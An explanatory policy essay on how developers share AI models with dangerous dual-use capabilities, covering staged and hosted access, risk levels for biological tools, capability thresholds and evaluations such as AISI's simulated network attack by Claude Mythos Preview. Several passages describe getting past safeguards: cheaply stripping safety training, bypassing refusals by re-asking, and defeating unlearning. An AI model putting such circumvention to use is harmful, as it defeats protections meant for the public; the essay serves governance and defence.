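# Standards for Sharing AI Models with Sensitive Capabilities

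## What is shared when an AI model is shared

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. A developer runs a large body of examples through the program and adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called model weights, until the outputs serve some purpose, such as continuing a text or predicting the shape of a protein. Developers share models with customers, other researchers and the public. There is little reason to object to sharing most models, but sharing raises concerns when a model has a dual-use capability, meaning an ability that can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm.

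A model that finds flaws in software helps maintainers repair them, but it also helps intruders exploit them first. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes tools that predict how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads among people. Vaccine developers want those predictions, and so might someone who hopes to design a worse variant of the virus. In both cases, the good and bad uses rely on the same ability, so it is hard to remove the bad use and keep the good one.

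Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, adds that AI is also dual-use in that people can modify a system built only for beneficial purposes to serve harmful ones. So a developer has to consider both what the model does at release and what a recipient could turn it into, which depends a good deal on which parts of the model the recipient holds.

### The parts of a model

Code is the least revealing part. It contains the model's algorithms and its architecture (the plan by which its numbers combine). Carter and Butchello note that code may be all a journal's reviewers need to judge a developer's contribution. But a recipient who has only the code must still find data and pay for the computing to train the model.

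A competent recipient with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train a model as good as the original. Publishing the code and data but withholding the weights therefore restricts access only when recipients cannot afford the training. When the data is scarce, such as a developer's own unpublished laboratory measurements, withholding it makes the model much harder to reproduce.

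The weights and code together make up the working model. Anyone who has them avoids the cost of training and can run the model, inspect it, pass it on, or fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples to change what it does). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Many people call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the phrase often overstates what the developer has shared, because many releases leave out the training data or the full code. Without these, outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This matters for science but does little to prevent misuse, which requires only the working model.

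Hardware is a stronger obstacle, at least for large models. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated what hardware was needed in early 2025 to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight language model from Meta, on one's own machines. At reduced numerical precision, the model needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. At the original precision, and with the longest inputs the model accepts, it needed twelve, which cost at least $300,000. Few private individuals will spend that much, although they can rent the same processors by the hour. Smaller models need less hardware, and small versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, ran on a personal computer. Their makers produced them by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities.

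A developer can also share knowledge of how it made the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) groups together the things that help others replicate a model: a technical paper on the training process, the training code, settings such as the number of examples the model processes at each step, and records of how its error fell during training. This information does not provide a working model, but it makes replication easier for a team with money and skill, and such teams sometimes need little of it. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

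Finally, an owner can let others use a model without giving them its weights. With hosted access, the model stays on the owner's servers and users send it requests, usually through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls another. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He argues that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and that hosting lets an owner lend the tool while keeping the information.

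For many users, a hosted model is more accessible than downloadable weights, because the host supplies the hardware and much of the expertise. Some owners offer both. Carter and Butchello cite AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model. Anyone may use a version of it through an API, and users who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation may download the weights.

Owners have also tried to keep some control by leaving out part of what they share. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Shevlane thinks this did not solve the problem, because users either found a substitute for the code online and had full use of the model, or could not use it at all. He concludes that, in general, no amount of "how-to" information is enough for the good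 uses but too little for the bad ones.

### What an owner can take back

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". People can copy and redistribute downloaded weights indefinitely, and the developer cannot control the copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after releasing a model: monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and retire the model. The developer loses all of these abilities for each downloaded copy.

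Users can also remove the safeguards inside the model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A licence can forbid such things, but somebody has to enforce it. According to Özcan and colleagues, Chinese military users allegedly adopted Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it.

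A developer can instead restrict the download to approved people. Solaiman regards this as a real but unreliable barrier, because the developer cannot see whether an approved user shares a password or sends the file to a colleague. Leaks can happen quickly. In 2022, the weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked before their planned release, twelve days after the company released it as a hosted model.

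With hosted access the owner keeps a hand on the model. Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that even simple monitoring, such as counting a user's queries or noticing an odd pattern in them, would flag unusual use, and the host can then ask questions or close the account. But the control has limits:

- Closing an account stops future use only. If the user already has a harmful design or a working attack, the host cannot recall it.
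- A user can collect enough answers to distil a rival model from them. Shevlane suggests quotas on queries as a check on this.
- Monitoring catches only what the host knows how to recognise, and Carter and Butchello describe many of the methods for biological tools as underdeveloped.
- All of it assumes that the weights stay where they are, and a thief who copies them ends the arrangement for good.

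An owner who starts by hosting a model can publish its weights later, but cannot take them back once they are published. When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, this seems a fairly strong reason to start with hosting. It is not conclusive, because outside researchers learn less from a model they cannot examine directly, and a small university laboratory may not be able to afford to run a hosting service.

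### How graded sharing developed

GPT-2 was the first prominent trial, in 2019, of an option between secrecy and publication. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a model of 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights) trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, spam and impersonations in bulk, so it released a much smaller version and held back the rest. In May it named the policy "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models in order of size and using the time between releases to study what people did with each.

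| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | Report on social impacts; template agreement for sharing models with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(The early announcements give the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million. OpenAI later put this down to an error in its counting.)

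During the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI shared the larger versions early with outside partners to help it decide when each was safe to publish. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the agreement, which barred partners from passing the model on and let OpenAI review their manuscripts for safety before publication. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Although partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, OpenAI published the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse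 so far".

Many people doubted at the time that the delay would do any good. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative; some of them held that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity. The lack of visible harm during the nine months does not show whether the delay helped. OpenAI was mostly watching public forums and conceded that it could miss the work of states and sophisticated criminals, and a harmless model would also have caused no visible harm. I think the replications are more informative for anyone planning a similar delay, because they show that withholding weights only delays access until somebody else trains an equivalent model.

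Shevlane's chapter shifted the question from when to release a model to how developers should structure access to it. He thought the debate about publication had focused too much on which information to release and which to conceal. Structured access means giving people controlled use of a model through an interface that the developer can monitor and close. It requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building another.

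GPT-2 does not qualify as structured access by this standard. Shevlane classes it as selective disclosure because OpenAI kept no control over the versions it had published. He also considers size a crude way to restrict capabilities, since the smaller models were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. His early example of structured access is GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. OpenAI sorted uses into those it generally allowed, those it forbade (such as spam) and those it judged case by case. The restricted programmes that developers ran for cybersecurity work in 2026 took the same approach.

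One objection to controlled access is that it gives a great deal of power to developers, who also have products to sell. Shevlane accepts this concern but replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He also argues that open release would not distribute this power, because being free to use a model doesn't give users any say in how others use it.

Solaiman's paper replaced the usual choice between "open" and "closed" with a gradient of six levels, drawn from systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. She separates simple hosted use, as on a website, from an API, which lets outsiders do more with the model. This distinction rarely matters for control, so "hosted access" can cover both. Outsiders can audit and study a more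 open system more easily, but its developer can do less about misuse. Staged release doesn't fit neatly on the scale, because it is a schedule and the other levels are forms of access. GPT-2, for example, had a staged release but was partly downloadable from its first day.

In a 2025 paper, Solaiman and her co-authors corrected the gradient to account for the fact that people cannot always use a component that is available. They proposed also considering the cost of running a system, the skill it demands and how useful it is to a given group. An open-weight model that needs $300,000 of processors may reach fewer people than a closed one with a free website.

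### Two ways to be wrong

Whatever form of sharing an owner chooses, it can mistakenly let in a dangerous user or keep out a legitimate one. The first error understandably gets more attention, but the second also harms people, such as hospital security staff who cannot test their own systems or a vaccine group that has to work without the best tool. Carter and Butchello warn that the usual signs of legitimacy favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

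Suppose that one applicant in a thousand means harm and the owner cannot tell which one. Admitting all of them is worthwhile only if the damage that person does is less than 999 times what a typical legitimate user gains. That is surely true for a grammar checker, but it may well not be for a tool that helps design pathogens. These figures are invented, and real owners seldom know either of them, but the same reasoning applies generally. A stricter check that uses no better information mostly admits fewer harmful users by turning away more legitimate ones. To reduce both errors, an owner has to learn more about the applicants or limit how much damage any one user can do.

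A host that admits the wrong user or refuses the right one can correct the error later by closing or opening an account, although it cannot undo harm already done. An owner who gives the weights to the wrong person cannot take them back. It therefore makes sense that Carter and Butchello ask less of people who use a risky biological tool through an API than of people who download it. They call admitting only users who meet stated criteria "managed access", the usual term in the life sciences.

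The holder of a sensitive model has several decisions to make, and the early ones limit the later ones. It must first judge how much harm the model could do, and then choose between open weights, restricted weights and hosted access. If it restricts access, it must decide how to check users and what each group may do. Such arrangements are most developed in cybersecurity. If it keeps the weights, it must decide which attackers to protect them against and how. Next it must set terms for outside researchers, who may need to see more of the model than customers do, and then decide which findings and data to pass on. Governments have begun to regulate several of these choices, so the holder must also check that its decisions comply with the law.

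## Rating a model's capacity for harm

Before deciding how to share a model, its owner needs to estimate the harm it could do. The estimate is usually a level, such as "medium" or "High", which determines how carefully the owner must handle the model. The estimate depends on what harmful work the model can do and how likely somebody is to succeed in hurting people with it. Carter and Butchello point out that judging this likelihood requires knowledge of how weapons programmes develop, where they get stuck and who might start one. Many developers have no access to people with that knowledge, so the published schemes mostly offer shortcuts.

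The shortcuts stand in for a calculation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). An analyst draws an attack tree, a diagram that branches into the ways an attack could go. For each leaf (the end of a branch), the analyst estimates a probability and an amount of harm. Then:

expected harm = the sum, over all leaves, of (probability of the leaf × harm at the leaf)

Good figures are hard to find for something as rare as a deliberate epidemic. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), analyses one scenario, in which a person or very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. It combines numerical estimates with the judgement of national security experts, partly because putting numbers on the risk shows which premises the experts disagree about. Anthrax and state weapons programmes would each need a separate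 analysis.

### Four levels for biological tools

Carter and Butchello's framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has four levels, each illustrated by a typical model. They offer it as a starting point because the field has no established best practice for assigning levels.

| Level | Misuse-relevant capability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules |
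| 2 | Low | Learns from varied protein or genome sequences across many forms of life; no laboratory validation |
| 3 | Medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity; unlikely to work for other viruses |
| 4 | High | Learns from genomes of high-risk pathogens; validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do |

A model's level determines who may download it. Anyone may download a level 1 model, but a level 4 model is available only to those with a specific project that requires it.

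A developer first considers how the tool could be misused. Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight categories of tool. For instance, a program that plans and automates experiments could help someone produce a biological agent in quantity. A tool is assigned a higher level the further it could take a user towards such an outcome.

Three other factors can raise the rating. The first is training on new experimental data. Data on pathogens is scarce, so a tool trained on new data may be able to do things that no tool built on public data can. The concern grows if the developer runs several rounds of experiments and improves the model after each. The second is the ability to produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, especially if a laboratory has confirmed that they work. The third is generality, because a tool that works across many organisms gives a malicious user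 more options.

Carter and Butchello do not weight these factors, and their examples suggest that simply counting them would mislead. They rate the level 2 model lower than the level 3 model even though it is far more general, apparently because nobody has validated its output in a laboratory and it is not geared toward a worrying function such as escaping immunity.

### The Global Risk Index

The misuse scenarios come from the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, which Webster and colleagues published in September 2025 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research institute RAND Europe. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The team defined the eight categories, found 1,131 tools and narrowed them to 57 at the frontier. It then assessed the maturity, availability and misuse-relevant capabilities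 of each of the 57 and combined these into a single score.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools as "Red" (high concern) and 15 as "Amber" (warranting case-by-case follow-up). Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 61.5% of the tools with high misuse potential were fully open source, which would be eight of the 13.

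Including availability in the score makes sense for a government surveying existing tools. It suits the owner of an unreleased model less well, because the owner has yet to decide how available the model will be. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise combines capability, accessibility and possible consequences in its tiers, and describes them as a heuristic, not a validated score. An owner can avoid circularity by rating the capability first and then assessing how the risk would change under each form of release. Carter and Butchello's framework works roughly this way.

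The Index also does not name the tools it rated. The hackathon paper *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a deliberate precaution against drawing attention to dangerous tools. That seems reasonable, but without the names, outsiders cannot check individual scores and developers cannot look up how a similar tool was rated.

### A worked rating

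Carter and Butchello's level 3 example is a model that designs variants of adeno-associated virus (AAV), which gene therapists use to carry genes into patients' cells. Many patients already have antibodies to AAV that can block the treatment, so a variant that evades those antibodies would be valuable.

The model belongs to the category of viral vector design. One misuse scenario for that category is improving the dangerous properties of a virus that has significant potential for harm. The ability to evade immunity is such a property, so the model's capability is worrying, but it applies only to AAV, which is not known to cause disease.

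The model produces new designs, which raises the rating. It learns from AAV genomes, and the example mentions no new experiments. It is also unlikely to generalise to other viruses, which lowers the rating. Level 3 seems right because the function is too close to a misuse scenario for level 2, and the model's restriction to AAV makes level 4 too high.

The rating is most likely to rise if there is evidence that the model works on a virus that makes people seriously ill. If the developer added such a virus to the training data, and laboratory results confirmed the model's predictions about which variants escape immunity, the model would closely resemble the level 4 example. More measurements on AAV alone would also count as new experimental data, but they would be a weaker reason to change the rating because they would mostly make the model better at a harmless task.

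### Why raters disagree

Raters can agree on what a tool does but disagree on how much it matters. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) assess ESM3, a general protein model whose smallest version is free to download for research, against the seven steps a biological attacker must complete, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: design, learning from results, building and weaponisation. They call these judgements subjective and express them in broad terms such as "realistic possibility".

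ESM3 is quite close to NTI's level 2 example, although its makers have tested at least one of its designs, a fluorescent protein, in the lab. Qureshi and colleagues still want its provider to carry the same legal duties as the makers of the riskiest general-purpose models. Their argument depends on small amounts of help adding up. To use invented figures, an attacker with an even chance at each of seven independent steps would have about a 0.8% chance of completing all seven. If a tool raised four of those chances to 70%, the overall chance would rise to 3%, nearly four times as high. But it would stay tiny if any one step remained almost impossible, and sceptics think that some steps do.

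Peppin and colleagues' *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative or limited in method, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Better evidence on biological tools is hard to get because, as GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes, using a tool to design a novel virus and then testing its virulence would be too dangerous and costly. The paper suggests that governments instead regularly survey the published literature for signs of dangerous capabilities. Such surveys will miss whatever developers don't publish.

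### Thresholds for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models usually set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the first of two thresholds, High, if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the second, Critical, if it could open unprecedented ones. For biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did.

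Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for producing known weapons and CB-2 for producing novel ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold describe much the same capability, which is significantly helping people with some technical education who want to make a known weapon.

Developers have often applied these thresholds without being sure that a model had reached them. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the High threshold in biology but treated it as High in 2025 as a precaution. It did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, according to that model's system card (the safety report published with a model). Seven months later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and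 Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2.

That last judgement shows how much ratings depend on wording. "Significant" help to a capable group falls short of CB-2, while "meaningful" help to a novice is enough for High, and neither word has a numerical definition. Anthropic used to specify in advance which test results would indicate that a model had passed a threshold. Version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer does, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* infers that Anthropic regards the literal wording as a poor proxy for the underlying risk. This view has some merit, since a model can pass a written test and still be of little use to an attacker. But relying on overall judgement also makes a developer's ratings harder for others to dispute.

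### A simulated attack on a network

Cybersecurity is easier to test than biology, because testers can let a model attack a network built for the purpose. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was given access to the network and told to attack it.

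Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office computing, so the failure is only weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial equipment.

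Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. But the exact rate may not matter much if an attacker can easily try again. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time.

A real company might notice the first failure and shut the intruder out. AISI's range had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and did not penalise the model for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access, but cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The test also had no comparison group of people attacking the same network with older tools. It is good evidence that the model has this capability, but poor evidence of how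 many more real attacks would succeed if people had the model.

### Novices in a laboratory

To find out what a model adds to a person's abilities, researchers need an experiment with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

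The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus (again AAV, which is harmless). Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

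Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is fair evidence against a very large average effect on people like the participants using mid-2025 models, but it provides little evidence about modest effects.

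The trial may understate the danger because the models have improved since, and because 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. It may also overstate the danger because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, and because the DNA task was simpler than real cloning. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The result also doesn't help much with CB-2, because trained scientists are better than novices at spotting a model's mistakes and asking the right follow-up questions.

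Earlier controlled studies and benchmarks suggested a larger effect than Hong and colleagues found in their trial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in the same month as the trial, interpreted the earlier evidence as suggesting that AI helps substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, but called for larger studies. The trial was one such study, and it gives some reason to discount high scores on written tests when the harmful task requires hands-on skill.

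### Who does the rating, and how long it lasts

Most developers rate their own models, and a high rating can delay a product or shrink its market. Some have not written down how they would do it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 2% for risk modelling because its framework defined no method and earned only a few marks for prioritising severe and probable risks. Carter and Butchello found that the makers of biological tools who had assessed their own work used ad hoc methods specific to their tools. RAND is building a calculator that will let them rate their tools more consistently, but does not intend the result to serve as a safety certificate. Tests by outsiders such as AISI are a useful check on a developer's evidence, but the developer still decides which level the evidence supports.

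Ratings also go out of date quickly. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts in May, a month after the first results. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck, but the new version also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10.

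A tool can become more dangerous even if nobody changes it. Many biological tools are hard to use without training, which gives some protection against misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, raises the possibility that AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) will operate such tools for people who lack that training. Before publishing a tool's weights, an owner should therefore consider how the tool would rate with a capable agent running it.

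### Harm compared with what is already available

Marginal risk is how much more harm to expect if a model's owner shares it than if the owner does not. Sharing a dangerous model may add little risk if anyone who wanted to misuse it could do the same by other means. For example, the marginal risk of sharing a tool that predicts protein structures may be small. NTI noted in spring 2026 that Boltz-2, which also predicts protein structures, was open source and widely used.

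Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a similar argument about Mythos Preview. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe. The first point matters for marginal risk, provided attackers can get the same abilities from GPT-5.5 as OpenAI offers it. The second is weaker, because serious attacks can take time to prepare or come to light, and the absence of a catastrophe after one launch does not establish that the next will be safe.

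The choice of baseline can determine a model's rating. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, whereas the control group in the laboratory trial had the internet of 2025 without language models. A current baseline suits a release decision because an attacker will use whatever exists now. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody reports. For example, ten releases that each raise an attacker's chances by 10% multiply them by 2.6. A fixed baseline shows that total increase. An owner therefore has reason to measure its model against both baselines, especially before an open release, since publishing the weights raises the current baseline for everyone else and makes the next similar model look harmless by comparison.

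## Choosing between open weights, restricted weights and hosted access

After rating a model, its owner can publish the weights, send them to approved recipients, host the model, release it in stages, or withhold it. These options differ in how much of the model's later use the owner can see and stop, and in what outsiders can learn from the model.

| Option | Control the owner keeps | Research outsiders can do |
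|---|---|---|
| Open weights | None over copies that people have downloaded | Study the internals, fine-tune the model, repeat an experiment years later |
| Weights for approved recipients | A list of who has the weights, and a licence to enforce | The same, but only for recipients |
| Hosted access | Monitoring, blocking, closing accounts, withdrawing the model | Test outputs, and fine-tune where the host offers it; the weights stay hidden |
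| Staged release | Full control over later stages, little over weights already out | Early users study the model first, and the owner can act on what they find |
| Withholding | Full control, as long as nobody steals the weights | Only what the owner does or commissions |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that some safety research requires access to the weights, including part of the work of the UK institute's own Model Transparency team. A host can also change or retire a model, and outside researchers can then no longer repeat their experiments on it. Withholding a model restricts research most and prevents outsiders from checking the owner's rating.

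### Matching the form of access to the risk

For biological tools, Carter and Butchello match each risk level to a group of users. They set one requirement for people who receive the full model and another for people who use it through an API.

| Risk level | Full model (code, data and weights), with limits on further sharing | API, with appropriate oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | All users | All users |
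| 2: low | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3: medium | Identifiable, legitimate users who have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Identifiable, legitimate users whose specific project cannot go ahead without it | Identifiable, legitimate users who have a reason to use it |

Above level 1, the requirement in the API column is always one step lower than in the full-model column. Checking users and monitoring their activity both reduce misuse, so a host that monitors activity can check users less strictly. The host can screen for requests involving high-risk pathogens, ask heavy users for more proof of identity, and keep the tool's guardrails in place. Someone who receives the full model can remove the guardrails, and nobody else would see how they used it afterward.

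The one-step reduction is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much of a reduction oversight justifies. It seems hardest to justify at level 2, where anyone may use the API. The host may notice a strange pattern of queries without knowing who sent them, and a blocked user can return under another name. The reduction also makes sense only if the host actually monitors use, so a developer who puts a tool on a server and never looks at the logs has done little to justify it.

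The gene-therapy model from the previous section, which designs AAV variants that escape patients' antibodies, is at level 3. Groups that want to download it must show that they are legitimate and give a reason, such as developing a treatment for patients who already have those antibodies. To use the API, they only have to show that they are legitimate.

Hosting suits this model well. Its legitimate users work on AAV, so a host can easily flag requests involving other viruses. The most worrying misuse would be fine-tuning the model on a virus that makes people seriously ill. A host can refuse to do that or inspect the data first, whereas a group with the weights could do it in private. For level 3 downloads, Carter and Butchello propose a licence that forbids any further sharing, while level 2 recipients may pass the tool on to other identifiable, legitimate users. They also suggest asking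 users to sign the licence instead of clicking to accept it, or letting them work with the weights on protected servers that prevent export.

None of this would stop a capable laboratory from training its own version if the model learned only from public AAV genomes.

Carter and Butchello advise developers of level 3 and 4 tools to plan for an API before they start training. They ask funders to offer free or cheap computing to those who manage access properly, to help with hosting costs.

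### The LLaMA leak

Sending weights only to approved people is a compromise between publishing and hosting, but the weights can still leak, as Meta's did in 2023. In February of that year, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights for non-commercial research and considered each application individually. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone with file-sharing software could download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not recall the ones people already had. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops.

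Meta's checks may have been good at picking out genuine researchers and still failed, because it takes only one recipient to leak the weights. Suppose that each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with 50 recipients and 63% with 1,000. An owner that relies on restricted downloads therefore has to keep the list of recipients short, which defeats much of the purpose of sharing.

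The LLaMA leak provides little evidence about how much harm leaking a 2026 model would cause, because the LLaMA models were far weaker. But it is good evidence that an owner should not share weights with anyone if it could not accept them becoming public.

### Conditions for opening the weights

Özcan and colleagues wrote *Beyond the Binary* in July 2025 and posted it in February 2026. They propose that developers open a model only as far as they can demonstrate that doing so is safe:

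- Most models could still have open weights, after tests against specific misuse scenarios.
- If a frontier model exceeds the safety thresholds but would clearly benefit science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. The precedents are dbGaP and UK Biobank, which share genetic and health data this way.
- Other researchers could use a sandbox, an isolated environment in which they work with the model without receiving its weights.
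- If none of these is safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

Government institutes such as AISI would develop the thresholds and the tests. A developer might then present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system meets a stated standard. Özcan and colleagues do not specify the thresholds, so developers could not yet apply their proposal as a standard. The LLaMA leak also shows a risk of the second tier. Credential checks make a leak less likely, but a frontier model that leaked from this tier would be one that had failed the test for open release.

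One developer's caution also achieves little if another publishes a similar model. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic kept closed and flagged in 2025 as possibly able to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated the same month, outscored it on a general index of capabilities. This comparison is only suggestive, because a model can do better on general benchmarks without being more useful to a weapons maker.

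### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Open release would be less risky if safeguards in the weights survived fine-tuning, but refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, generally does not. AISI says that anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's cyber tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, its testers got past the refusals by asking again. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

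Researchers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove. Some train a model to resist tampering, so that fine-tuning it for a harmful purpose works badly. Others use "unlearning", which aims to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model and leave the rest. Özcan and colleagues consider both promising but early-stage, and doubt whether unlearned knowledge stays gone when somebody retrains the model. Their doubt is justified, because other researchers have defeated several published defences of this kind, in some cases by changing little more than the fine-tuning settings.

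Filtering the training data removes dangerous material before the model can learn it, so an attacker has to teach the model new information instead of uncovering information it already contains. In published experiments, filtered language models have withstood considerably more fine-tuning than models with refusal training or unlearning. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information included in a prompt. Filtering may also protect biological models less, since an attacker can often download the missing genomes and fine-tune on them. Researchers have recovered some of the missing ability in a genome model this way.

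Filtering is therefore worthwhile for a developer that has already decided to publish, because it makes misuse harder and stops casual attempts. None of these methods is reliable enough to justify publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

### Giving defenders the model first

Staged release meant publishing larger and larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2026 it more often meant giving the same model to defenders before everyone else. Fortune (2026) reported that in April Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of large technology companies whose software many other services depend on, so they could strengthen their systems. About two months later, it made a version with guardrails available to paying customers. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus mocked this as a sudden discovery that the model was no longer too dangerous to release.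 But Anthropic may have always intended the head start to be temporary. It also kept the weights, so it could still monitor and block customers.

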